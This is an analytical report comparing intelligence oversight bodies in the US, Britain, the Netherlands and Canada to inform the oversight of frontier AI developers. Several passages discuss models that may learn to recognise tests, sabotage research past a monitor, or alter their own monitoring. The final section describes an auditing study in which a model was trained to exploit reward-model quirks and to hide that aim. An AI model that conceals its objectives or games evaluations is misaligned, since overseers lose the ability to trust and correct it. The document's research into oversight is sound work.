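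The board examined the government's claimed successes and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, whom the FBI might have found anyway. The dissenters called this test too narrow, since intelligence can also help by ruling out a suspected connection.

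Walton had raised similar doubts in 2009. The government cited 275 reports that the programme had produced for the FBI and three preliminary investigations based on them. He wrote that opening an investigation did not "seem particularly significant" and demanded a sworn account of the programme's value from the FBI's director. The court then continued to renew the programme. Walton's question was a good one, but the court relied on officials who supported the programme to answer it. The board looked at what had happened in individual cases.

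Later in 2014, the board found that the NSA's surveillance of foreigners' internet communications was valuable and that its core was lawful. This makes the board's criticism of the phone records programme more persuasive, because it shows that the board was willing to approve a large secret programme.

The court's approvals had meanwhile gained more public weight than they deserved. At a Senate hearing, Barbara Mikulski told James Clapper that 36 legal opinions had found the phone-records programme constitutional. The blog emptywheel objects that she was counting routine renewals as if the court had examined the question each time. Secret authorisations, most of them without a written explanation of the programme's legality, were thus used to legitimise it in public.

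The board's independence has since proved fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the removed members sued, and Walton, sitting as an ordinary district judge, ruled in May that their dismissal was unlawful. An appeals court put his ruling on hold that summer. An overseer of AI models would need protection against this kind of removal.

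### Advisers who can argue the other side

In 2015, Congress responded to the phone-records controversy by requiring the FISA court to seek outside advice more often. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint at least one cleared adviser unless it finds this inappropriate. These advisers may be lawyers or technical experts, and they can argue for privacy or explain how a technology works.

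Advisers to the surveillance court have influenced some cases. In 2015, one argued that the FBI's rules for searching Americans' communications were too loose, but the court rejected her argument. In 2018, after hearing from advisers again, the court ruled that the FBI's revised procedures violated both the surveillance law and the Constitution. The Brennan Center (2019), a law and policy institute, describes how the government appealed and lost. The FBI then had to change its procedures, so secret oversight forced a correction in this case after the court had heard both sides.

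Such contests are rare. In 2024 the government submitted 352 applications, not counting its requests to renew the programme that targets foreigners abroad. The courts appointed advisers seven times, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. A law passed that year makes appointing an adviser the default when the court reviews those renewal requests, but the court may decline if an appointment would cause undue delay.

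An adviser can challenge a legal argument but normally works from the government's account of the facts. Nobody appointed an adviser to examine the Page applications, and one might not have found the errors without seeing the FBI's files. Similarly, an adviser who argued against an AI company's safety case could expose weak reasoning, but someone else would have to check whether the company had run its tests as described.

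### How much credit the overseers deserve

Justice Department lawyers spotted the problem with the alert list, and the government itself disclosed the facts about upstream collection. But the court's rules gave those lawyers a reason to report what they learned, and its orders led to the discovery of the internet-data problem. Self-reporting works better when an overseer can punish concealment and asks detailed follow-up questions.

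Oversight that relies on self-reporting works less well when the people reporting are mistaken, and may not work at all when they intend to deceive. The inspector general discovered that an FBI lawyer had altered an email because the office could compare versions of the document. California's Office of Emergency Services, which relies on developers' own summaries, is more like the FISA court in 2006, while the verifiers proposed in the *FRONTIER Act* would be more like an inspector general.

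### What the released documents leave out

The government blacks out much of what it releases, and it can change its mind about what is secret. The courts' statistics for 2024 originally did not show the number of government requests to renew surveillance of foreigners abroad, which was classified. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts restored the figure in June 2025, in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, because the executive branch no longer considered it classified.

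Some records emerge only after years of litigation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that sued for records of surveillance-rule violations, reports that in March 2026 a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to hand them over, including 28 pages from the FBI.

The telephone calls in which the court's staff question the government's lawyers also remain private. Much of the court's best work may happen in these calls, when staff get a weak application improved or dropped before a judge has to rule. The published figures record the results of some of these calls but not what was wrong with the applications, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the changes prevented serious mistakes.

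Errors that nobody reported to the court are also missing. Of these records, the inspector general's check of 29 applications comes closest to measuring how often judges approved applications that contained errors, but it tested only whether the FBI could support what it had written.

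## How much time and technical knowledge overseers have

Access to a company's files is useful only if overseers have time to read them and know enough to notice problems. The members of Congress who oversee intelligence have usually been short of both time and relevant background. Government AI institutes employ people who can test a frontier model, but the American institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, and staff at the larger British one do not learn how companies train their models.

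### What Zegart counted in Congress

In *Eyes on Spies*, Zegart argues that many of the biggest problems with intelligence oversight lie in Congress as an institution, whichever party controls it. Much of her evidence also appears in a shorter essay, *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. She interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission had called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and warned that it would be exceedingly difficult to fix.

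Zegart also compared the intelligence committees with others in Congress:

| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| Senators with at least ten years on the committee, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
| House members with at least ten years on the committee | 5% | Armed Services 32%; Banking 23% |
| House hearings in 2005, open and secret | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
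| Bills considered per year in the Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15%, from 40 to 34 | Armed Services up 59%; Banking about level |

The figures for hearings and bills measure how active an intelligence committee is, but a committee can do good work with few of either. The figures also leave out staff telephone calls and, as Zegart concedes, any deterrent effect.

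Tenure is a better guide to members' knowledge, because few arrive with any knowledge of intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had worked for an intelligence agency, whereas typically a third or more of the armed services committees' members had military experience. House rules limited most members of the intelligence committee to four two-year terms, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. Senator Bob Graham said learning the basics took half of a member's eight years.

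Some defend term limits as a way to stop members from growing too close to the agencies. This worry seems reasonable, given that the well-informed members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became promoters of nuclear power. Zegart replies that Congress has never applied the same logic to the armed services committees. She thinks the limits survive because they let members move on to committees that do more for their voters. Former CIA director Michael Hayden told her that nobody "gets a bridge built or a road paved" by overseeing intelligence. Powerful legislators have become less common on the Senate committee, where the share of members who also held leading posts elsewhere in the chamber fell from 73% in 1987 to 33% in 2007.

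Zegart's findings also weaken the argument that legislators in restricted briefings can always cut off funding. The intelligence committees recommend spending, but separate appropriations subcommittees provide it. In fiscal 2010 the Senate's defence subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, of which intelligence was less than a tenth. Senator Kit Bond said the subcommittee usually got through the intelligence bill in about 20 minutes. Agencies could therefore appeal to appropriators who had little time for scrutiny. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to end a secret satellite programme, and the appropriators overruled it both times. The programme's cost had reportedly risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion.

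Zegart doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive told Congress everything immediately, because a briefing is only as good as the questions people ask in it. If she is right, giving legislators clearance to learn about internal AI models would achieve little unless they also had help understanding the models.

Her account of the incentives may fit AI less well. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll after the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A seat on an AI committee might therefore attract ambitious members. But secret work would still win them no votes, so they would probably spend more of their time on public hearings.

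### The technical help available to Congress

Legislators can make up for their own lack of expertise by hiring people who have it. Congress once had an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, that advised committees on the science behind their decisions. It closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it. Congress still has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. Zegart writes that many people regard the GAO as one of Congress's strongest tools for oversight.

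In 2008 about 1,000 GAO employees held top-secret clearances, but only 73 were cleared for Sensitive Compartmented Information. These figures cover staff of every kind, so the number who could have assessed advanced software must have been smaller. Even the 73 could do little to oversee the CIA, because intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had kept GAO from auditing it for more than 40 years.

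The intelligence committees have instead hired many former employees of the agencies they oversee, according to the R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill*. They know where to look, but some later return to the agencies. Mieke Eoyang, a former House committee aide, worried that these staff could become attached to particular programmes and contractors. She also called questioning agency leaders "a game of 20 questions" in which they answered only if a member phrased the question precisely.

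An AI developer could evade questions even more easily by answering them literally, since fewer legislators know the vocabulary of AI. If a legislator asked whether any model was training its successor, an executive could truthfully answer no because an employee had started the run, even if a model had written most of the training code.

ExecutiveGov reports that Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos in May 2026, one of the first for Congress. A demonstration can help people who would not follow a technical paper understand a capability. But the committee would need staff who can design and run their own tests to find out what else the model can do.

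### What the AI institutes can afford

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more technical capacity than any congressional committee. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, but the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees in all. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and the government has backed the institute with £360 million.

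Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Institute for Progress puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counts part of a temporary loan from another federal fund.

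The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends giving CAISI $84 million a year to cover all of its tasks in the administration's AI plan. It estimates that a minimal version of that work would need $26 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. The institute is campaigning for a larger budget, so its estimate is partly advocacy, but it publishes its assumptions. It puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contractors.

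A bill by Representative Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The bill would only authorise the spending, so appropriators would still have to provide the money.

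CAISI has had problems with leadership turnover as well as money. It hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. Defenders of the move hope it will bring the center more influence and funding. But an organisation this small would be weakened by losing three experienced people, and critics fear that the White House could soften its findings to please the industry.

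The *FRONTIER Act*'s threshold for a "very large" developer is $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A company that only just met it would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year, about 330 times CAISI's budget. This ratio overstates the difference in staff, because much of a developer's spending goes to computing.

An inspector also needs fewer people than a developer. AISI's testers have to find only one way past a model's safeguards, while the developer has to block every way it can think of. A small team can therefore show that a model is unsafe much more easily than it can show that one is safe. The public may still take the team's silence to mean that a model is safe.

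### What an overseer has to be able to judge

Suppose a developer tells a cleared overseer, based on a test, that its new internal model is not good enough at hacking to be dangerous. The overseer has to judge whether the test drew out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Performance depends heavily on the model's tools and instructions and on how many attempts it gets. According to the Institute for Progress, evaluators have to experiment to find the best combination. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it failed because a question was faulty.

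The number of attempts alone can change whether a model is likely to complete a task. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are rarely fully independent, so the true figure may be lower. But an overseer who heard only "20%" could seriously underestimate a patient attacker's chance of success.

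Overseers need technical knowledge to assess a safety argument. A developer might argue that its internal model cannot sabotage research because a second model monitors it, and that the monitor caught 95% of the harmful actions that staff planted as a test. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the planted actions resemble what a capable model would really try and the monitor covers every system the model can reach. A good lawyer might spot a gap in the monitor's coverage, but judging whether the planted actions are realistic requires someone who knows how such models misbehave.

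Training changes are harder still to assess. If a model behaves badly in a test and then passes after retraining, it may have improved, or it may have learned to recognise the test. AISI studies whether models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, but according to The New York Times, its researchers receive no information about how leading companies train and build their models. Unlike Zegart's legislators, these researchers have the expertise to understand training records but no access to them.

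An institute's headcount is a poor guide to how well it would answer such questions. Ten people who have trained large models may judge a retraining better than a hundred who have only tested finished models. A large group of specialists can also miss an obvious fault when each sees only part of a system, as happened with the NSA's alert list.

### Hiring experts without hiring their interests

Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly led a team at OpenAI, and other senior figures at the institute have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has still found serious faults in every leading model it has tested. It is harder to tell whether staff who hope to work for a developer later would challenge it as firmly over a disputed judgement as over a clear failure.

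Permanent technical staff with clearances would have the least reason to please a future employer, if they stayed, but the government struggles to find them. NIST's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* cites a "severe shortage of candidates" as the reason CAISI can hire directly. The job also requires a confidential disclosure of financial interests, which lets CAISI, but not the public, check for conflicts. Congress could recruit similar people for a committee, though the executive branch would still decide who got a clearance.

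Higher pay would help to keep experts. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages. CAISI can pay senior researchers more than the top of the ordinary federal scale, which is about $195,000 in Washington. But paying 20 experts $1 million each would use up the whole $20 million in Obernolte's bill. Pay exemptions are therefore affordable for a few key people but won't close the gap with industry for everyone else.

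Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, prefers "tours of duty," in which experts serve for a limited time, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The proposed BRIDGE AI Act would similarly bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into the federal cybersecurity agency. Short stays keep an institute's knowledge current in a fast-changing field. They also create the sharpest conflicts of interest, because someone on loan from a developer might have to inspect their employer or read a rival's trade secrets. Rules could bar them from both, but there are so few frontier developers that they might then have little left to inspect. Specialists from national laboratories and universities would be safer choices.

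Part-time standing advisers are cheaper and could keep their clearances between cases, as the FISA court's advisers do. They would be better suited to assessing a disputed safety argument than to doing weeks of testing. Professors who advise the government may also consult for AI companies or depend on them for access to models, so an overseer would have to check them for conflicts of interest as carefully as it checks its own staff.

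Strict rules on shareholdings are possible but expensive for the people they affect. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Few recruits would give up as much. Selling shares also doesn't remove the conflict of interest for overseers who hope to get a job at a developer later. Banning them from returning to industry for a year or two would deter some candidates who would have accepted the low pay.

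A slower remedy is to train more experts outside the companies. The same House committee voted 29–0 to establish in law the National AI Research Resource, which offers academics and students computing power, data and tools. Obernolte argued that without such help, only large companies might be able to do advanced research, "behind closed doors." Training experienced inspectors this way would take years, and companies could still hire them away.

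## Comparing legislators, judges and expert panels across countries

Britain, the Netherlands and Canada oversee their intelligence agencies with different mixes of legislators, judges and technical experts. Their records do not show that one profession reliably finds more than the others. The most useful evidence comes from Britain, where a committee of legislators investigated the same subject twice and reached very different conclusions. The committee had far more documents the second time, which suggests that access matters more than who the overseers are. But their profession still affects which questions they ask and what they can do with the answers.

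### One committee, two inquiries into rendition

Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee in 1994 to examine MI5, which works mainly inside Britain, SIS (also called MI6), which spies abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Its nine members come from both Houses and see highly classified material. In 2007 the prime minister still appointed its members, after consulting the main opposition leaders.

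The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Rendition* (2007) examined whether British intelligence agencies had helped the United States with rendition, the transfer of suspects between countries outside the normal legal process. The committee found no evidence that the agencies had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", which it defined as transfer to secret or unlawful detention with a real risk of torture or other cruel treatment. It was satisfied that they had played no part in the capture or transfer of Martin Mubanga, a British national whom the Americans sent to Guantánamo Bay. It also accepted American assurances, passed on by the prime minister, that no detainees had travelled through Diego Garcia, a British island territory.

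The 2007 report did criticise MI5 and SIS for being slow to notice a pattern of American renditions during 2002, and it said that government departments had struggled to establish the facts from their own records. That difficulty should have made the committee more cautious, because several of its reassuring findings depended on official searches of those records.

The committee later returned to the subject with much better material. Sir Peter Gibson, a retired judge, had begun a separate inquiry, but the government closed it in 2012 because police investigations prevented him from taking evidence. The committee received more than 30,000 documents from his inquiry and requested another 10,000. The work took 30,000 staff hours, or roughly 17 years of one person working full time.

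The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018) counted the following conduct by British personnel between 2001 and 2010:

| Conduct | Cases or incidents |
|---|---|
| Kept supplying questions or intelligence when they knew of mistreatment, suspected it or should have | 232 |
| Received intelligence from detainees when they knew of mistreatment or should have suspected it | 198 |
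| Heard about apparent mistreatment from a foreign agency | 128 |
| Suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations proposed by others | 28 |
| Heard from detainees that others had mistreated them | 25 |
| Failed to act to prevent a rendition | 23 |
| Supplied intelligence that enabled a rendition | 22 |
| Apparently witnessed mistreatment | 13 |
| Threatened a detainee verbally | 9 |
| Paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition | 3 |
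| Took direct part in mistreatment administered by others | 2 |

One case can appear in several rows, so the figures cannot be added together. They are also based on the committee's reading of incomplete records. The committee found no evidence that British officers had physically mistreated detainees themselves, and no "smoking gun" showing a policy of ignoring American abuse. However, British agencies had financed or offered to finance three renditions, which the committee described as extraordinary because of the real risk of torture or other cruel treatment. Britain had also learned by then that two detainees had passed through Diego Garcia.

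A footnote in the 2018 report explains one of the errors in the first report. The agencies had not told the committee the full facts about Mubanga during the earlier inquiry, so it wrongly concluded that they had not been involved in his rendition.

The case of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, shows how a court could extract information that cleared legislators had not received. The committee had found it understandable, though regrettable, that MI5 did not seek assurances about his treatment in 2002, given how little MI5 then knew about American methods. In May 2008 MI5 wrote to correct the record. Before one of its officers interviewed Mohamed in Pakistan, the Americans had given it information showing that he had been intentionally deprived of sleep. MI5 found this while reviewing its files for a case in which Mohamed's lawyers sought documents.

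Poor internal reporting probably contributed as well. When the agencies surveyed their staff in 2004 to prepare for an earlier inquiry by the committee, the staff reported only 15 of 83 incidents. The committee did not accept the agencies' explanation. A cleared overseer of an AI company could face the same problem if the company answered questions by asking employees what they remembered instead of searching its logs.

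For the second inquiry, the committee asked to interview 23 people from SIS and intended to request a similar number from MI5. Prime Minister Theresa May ruled out anyone who had been junior at the time or had been involved in legal proceedings, which left four. Those four could not discuss specific operations, and the committee could not quote them. It ended the inquiry rather than accept these terms. The committee was itself responsible for at least one other gap in the evidence. Jack Straw, foreign secretary from 2001 to 2006, said in the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Rt Hon Jack Straw* (2018) that he would have given evidence if the committee had asked him.

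The 2018 report nonetheless revealed much that outsiders had not known. Academics who had researched Britain's role for years wrote in The Conversation's *The stain of Britain's part in torture and rendition will never wash* that British involvement was even greater than they had documented. The judge who heads the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) agreed to review the government's guidance on detainees, as IPCO (2018) announced the same day. New principles replaced the guidance in 2020. Kenneth Clarke, a former minister, asked the government to reinstate the judge-led inquiry, according to parliamentary proceedings republished in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd July 2018* (2018). The government refused a year later, so most of the committee's questions for the officers remain unanswered.

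### Legislators and judges on the same surveillance programme

In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed PRISM, through which the NSA obtains communications from American internet companies. Newspapers reported allegations that GCHQ had used it to get around British law. The Intelligence and Security Committee examined lists of the people GCHQ had monitored through these arrangements, the email addresses and other identifiers it had asked about, and the warrants that covered them. The committee also read some of the resulting intelligence reports, which it chose itself.

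On July 17, 2013, the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Statement on GCHQ's Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme* called the allegation "unfounded." A minister had already signed an interception warrant in each case where GCHQ had sought information from the United States. William Hague, the foreign secretary, quickly welcomed the statement as clearing GCHQ of illegal activity. But the committee had also noted that some of the legislation was expressed in general terms, and said it would consider whether the law was still adequate.

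Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other campaign groups took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about secret surveillance. British agencies normally refuse to confirm or deny what they do, which would have made a public argument difficult. The tribunal solved this by assuming that the leaked allegations were true (*Liberty/Privacy No 2*, 2014). Lawyers for both sides could then argue in public for five days about whether such conduct would be lawful.

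The judges also held a closed hearing about the agencies' unpublished rules. The campaign groups could not attend, but a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal could argue for disclosure and make points on their behalf. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Past intelligence sharing by GCHQ unlawful* (2015), the closed hearings led to the release of more information about the safeguards for intercepted material.

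In February 2015 the tribunal declared that the intelligence-sharing regime had breached human rights law before those disclosures but now complied with it, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2015). Bernal, in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, calls this the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen years. He points out that the agencies disclosed the rules only because the groups sued, and that the groups knew enough to sue only because of Snowden.

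The committee's and the tribunal's findings were consistent, since the legislators had asked whether GCHQ was evading the warrant requirement and the judges asked whether the public could know enough about the rules. Together they learned more than either did alone. But the judges' correction was modest, because GCHQ could continue the same practice once the government had described the rules in public.

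Bernal quotes the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's claim to have "very distinct advantages" over the committee. The tribunal had a good case, because its procedure let the agencies' opponents argue their side. Yet it also called the committee "robustly independent", counted the committee's oversight among the protections against abuse, and set out its PRISM findings at length in the judgment. If the agencies had misled the committee, as they had over Mubanga, the tribunal might have been reassured by a mistaken finding, so a second overseer adds less protection than it seems to when it relies on the first one's work.

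### Judges with inspectors and scientists

Britain added a stronger form of judicial oversight in 2016. Under its "double lock," a minister and then a judicial commissioner must approve warrants for the most intrusive surveillance powers, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 31st March 2025* (2025). The commissioners are serving or recently retired senior judges. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, describes their staff of almost fifty, including inspectors, lawyers and communications experts.

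IPCO can therefore send its own inspectors to see how an agency used its powers, which the FISA court cannot do. IPCO is a small organisation, but its remit covers more than 600 public authorities, as Keir Starmer told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 16th December 2025*, 2025).

The commissioners refuse few applications. Public authorities obtained just under 360,000 authorisations across all surveillance powers in 2023, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025), though only some of these required a judge's approval. As with the FISA court, the number of refusals understates the scrutiny. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* notes that commissioners regularly ask for more information before deciding.

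A Technology Advisory Panel helps the commissioners understand new methods of surveillance. Computer Weekly reports that the panel consists of six experts led by Muffy Calder, a computer scientist whose research includes AI. The panel has published a framework for judging whether an AI model used in surveillance is suitable and proportionate, according to IPCO (2025). The framework supports decision-makers but does not replace the legal test.

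Like the FISA court, the commissioners still depend on being given accurate information. In 2019 the commissioner learned that MI5 had for years kept intercepted material in a computer system without adequate controls over copying and deletion. Judges had approved warrants after MI5 assured them that proper safeguards existed. Inspectors investigated after MI5 reported the problem, but neither they nor the technical experts had discovered it themselves.

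### The Dutch board and its reviewers

The Netherlands divides approval and later review between two bodies. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 created a three-member board (the TIB), which rules on whether a minister's permission to use certain intrusive powers is lawful. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the agency cannot proceed. At least two members must have been judges, and the third seat has gone to a technical expert. A separate committee, the CTIVD, examines what the agencies do afterwards and handles complaints.

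An engineer on the board can raise questions that judges might not. A judge might accept that hacking a server is necessary to reach a suspect, but an engineer may realise that the method could also disrupt thousands of other customers. Unlike the British advisers, the engineer has a vote, so the board cannot simply set that concern aside as advice.

In 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD's complaints branch ordered the agencies to destroy five large datasets that they had kept too long. The branch could judge how the agencies had handled the data, which nobody could have known when the TIB was deciding whether to allow its collection.

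But prior approval did not suit fast-moving cyber operations well. The agencies complained that a hacker could switch to another server while they waited for a new permission. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of the scrutiny of operations against hostile states' hackers from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can intervene during an operation. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 because he thought the plan would remove much of the board's power to assess technical risks in advance. Both sides had a point, since a reviewer who intervenes during an operation can respond to changing circumstances but cannot undo harm that has already happened.

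### Canada's three overseers

Canada gives cleared parliamentarians, experts and a former judge separate jobs. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created in 2017, reports to the prime minister, who can have sensitive passages removed before publication. Ministers can withhold some information from the committee. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, has appointed members and professional staff, and may see almost everything the agencies hold except cabinet secrets. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, decides whether the minister's reasons for certain authorisations are reasonable, and must approve those authorisations before the agencies can act on them.

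In 2023, after press leaks about Chinese interference in elections, the Canadian government asked both the parliamentary committee and the review agency to investigate. The agency focused on how intelligence had moved through the government and why important warnings had not always reached the right people. The committee examined foreign interference more broadly. In June 2024 it reported that some fellow parliamentarians had been "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign states' efforts, but secrecy rules prevented it from naming them.

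Their report caused a political uproar because the accused legislators were not identified, so they could neither defend themselves nor be ruled out. In January 2025, Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, who led a public inquiry into the same subject, said she had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament. She thought the committee had stated some of its findings more firmly than the intelligence justified.

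This was the opposite of the British committee's mistake in 2007. Security-cleared legislators may raise too much alarm or too little, and the public cannot correct either error without seeing the evidence. Canada needed another investigator with access to the same intelligence to resolve the matter.

### How the four kinds of overseer compare

The comparison also includes executive officials because government institutes test AI models and British ministers sign surveillance warrants. The scores below are rough judgements based on examples that show what can happen but not how often.

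| | Legislators | Executive officials | Judges | Expert panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Medium: a prime minister blocked the British committee's witnesses | Low: the White House planned to move senior CAISI officials into its own staff | High: the British tribunal ruled against GCHQ | Medium: President Trump removed three members of the US privacy board |
| Technical expertise | Low: few members of Congress have worked in intelligence | High at AISI, which has about 100 technical staff | Low without help: British commissioners use a scientific panel | High: the Dutch board has had a technical member |
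| Access | Varies: 40,000 documents for the 2018 inquiry, much less in 2007 | Varies: AISI can test models but receives no training details | Usually narrow: FISA judges rely on the government's application | Wide in Canada, where the review agency sees almost all agency files |
| Speed | Varies: about a month for PRISM, years for rendition | High: a British minister can approve an urgent warrant before a judge reviews it | High for warrants, low for complaints: the PRISM ruling came 20 months after the leak | Medium: the US privacy board took about seven months to report on phone records |
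| Public mandate | High: voters elect most of them | Medium: they answer to elected leaders | Low: governments appoint them | Low: governments appoint them |
| Risk of capture | High: the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted nuclear power | High: governments want to use the models they test | Medium: judges often hear only one side | High for AI: many experts have worked for developers |

The British committee improved greatly between 2007 and 2018, though its members were still legislators. Its expertise probably grew too, since it had more staff, but the documents alone were enough to disprove some of its earlier findings.

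### Why the comparison cannot settle the matter

Even the two British inquiries differed in several ways that could each explain part of the improvement. Between them, a 2013 law strengthened the committee, and its members changed. A new government had taken office in 2010, so later ministers had less to lose from an inquiry into their predecessors' decisions. Lawsuits had forced the release of documents, and the US Senate had published its findings on CIA interrogation. Most of the officers involved had left their posts.

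Comparing countries is harder still. In 2018, Dutch voters narrowly opposed the new intelligence law in an advisory referendum, which pressured the government to show restraint. Canada's agencies are smaller than America's and rely heavily on intelligence from allies. An overseer that works well in one country may depend on habits of cooperation that another lacks.

Scandals also make new overseers look better than they are. Governments tend to create or strengthen an oversight body after a scandal, when leaked documents tell investigators where to look and agencies are anxious to seem cooperative. If the body then finds more than its predecessor did, its design may be only part of the reason.

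A fair test would give legislators, judges and experts the same files and the same question, without letting them see one another's answers. Nobody has run this test in full on real secrets. Canada's two reviews of foreign interference came fairly close, but the reviewers had different remits and powers.

### A mixed design for an AI developer

These cases give some guidance on how to divide the work. If a company wants to let a new internal model start training runs without an employee's approval, technical inspectors should establish the facts. They would need continuing access to the model, the logs and the training records, as well as the right to interview junior staff, which the British committee never obtained. They would test the model and the company's monitoring of it. Like the *FRONTIER Act*'s verifiers, they should report to the company and the other overseers at the same time.

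A small panel could then decide whether the plan met a standard set in law. The Dutch board's example suggests giving technical members a vote. An AI panel should probably have more engineers than judges, because most disputed facts would be technical. A judge should still preside, to keep the panel to the legal standard and settle arguments about access. A cleared adviser, like those of the FISA court, could argue against the company's case.

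The inspectors would have to keep watching after an approval, because changes to the model could make the approval outdated, much as a Dutch permission could become outdated when a hacker changed servers. Prior approval makes most sense for a few large steps that would be hard to reverse, and routine changes can be left to inspection.

Government officials would be useful for tests that require classified information, such as how foreign hackers operate. They could also act first in an emergency and face review by the panel within days. They should not be the only overseers, because the government has an interest in using the models.

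Legislators are poorly placed to approve individual models, but they could effectively question the people who do. They could receive the panel's decisions and a list of every document or interview the company refused, then ask for explanations in public hearings. They would also write the legal standard and fund the inspectors. If secrecy prevented them from naming a company, they could still describe the practice that worried them, though Canada's experience suggests that another body should first check their account of the evidence.

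Employees and outside groups would need somewhere to take a complaint. The panel could adopt the British tribunal's use of assumed facts to hold a public hearing on whether a company may let a model alter the system that monitors it, without requiring the company to confirm that it had done so. People outside the small group of cleared overseers could then challenge the reasoning.

Each of these bodies should publish what it examined itself and what it took on trust, including from other overseers, so that they don't leave the checking to one another, as overseers do in Gailmard's model. A government without the money or qualified people to fill every role should start with the inspectors, because judges and legislators could use the inspectors' evidence but would struggle to collect it themselves.

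## Experiments on how access changes what AI auditors find

Inspectors can establish facts only from what a developer lets them examine. AI researchers have measured how much this matters by hiding a known flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Auditors who can only talk to the model often miss the flaw. Fuller access helps, but not reliably. None of these experiments tested auditors against a company that was hiding something.

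### One hidden aim, four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model an objective that it did not disclose when asked, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective.

The model's aim was to get high scores from a reward model, an automated grader of its answers during training. Such graders have quirks that a model can learn to exploit. The researchers first taught their model about a set of these quirks, then trained it to exploit some of them. It came to do whatever it predicted the grader would score highly, including things that had never been rewarded. They also trained it to conceal this aim.

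Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The first three could search the training data for documents about the grader, and they could use the weights to run interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts people can read. An auditor limited to conversation might notice that the model recommended bottled water too often, but could not infer from that habit alone that a grader was involved.

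The fourth team's result is a single trial, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. Human teams cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data found the aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

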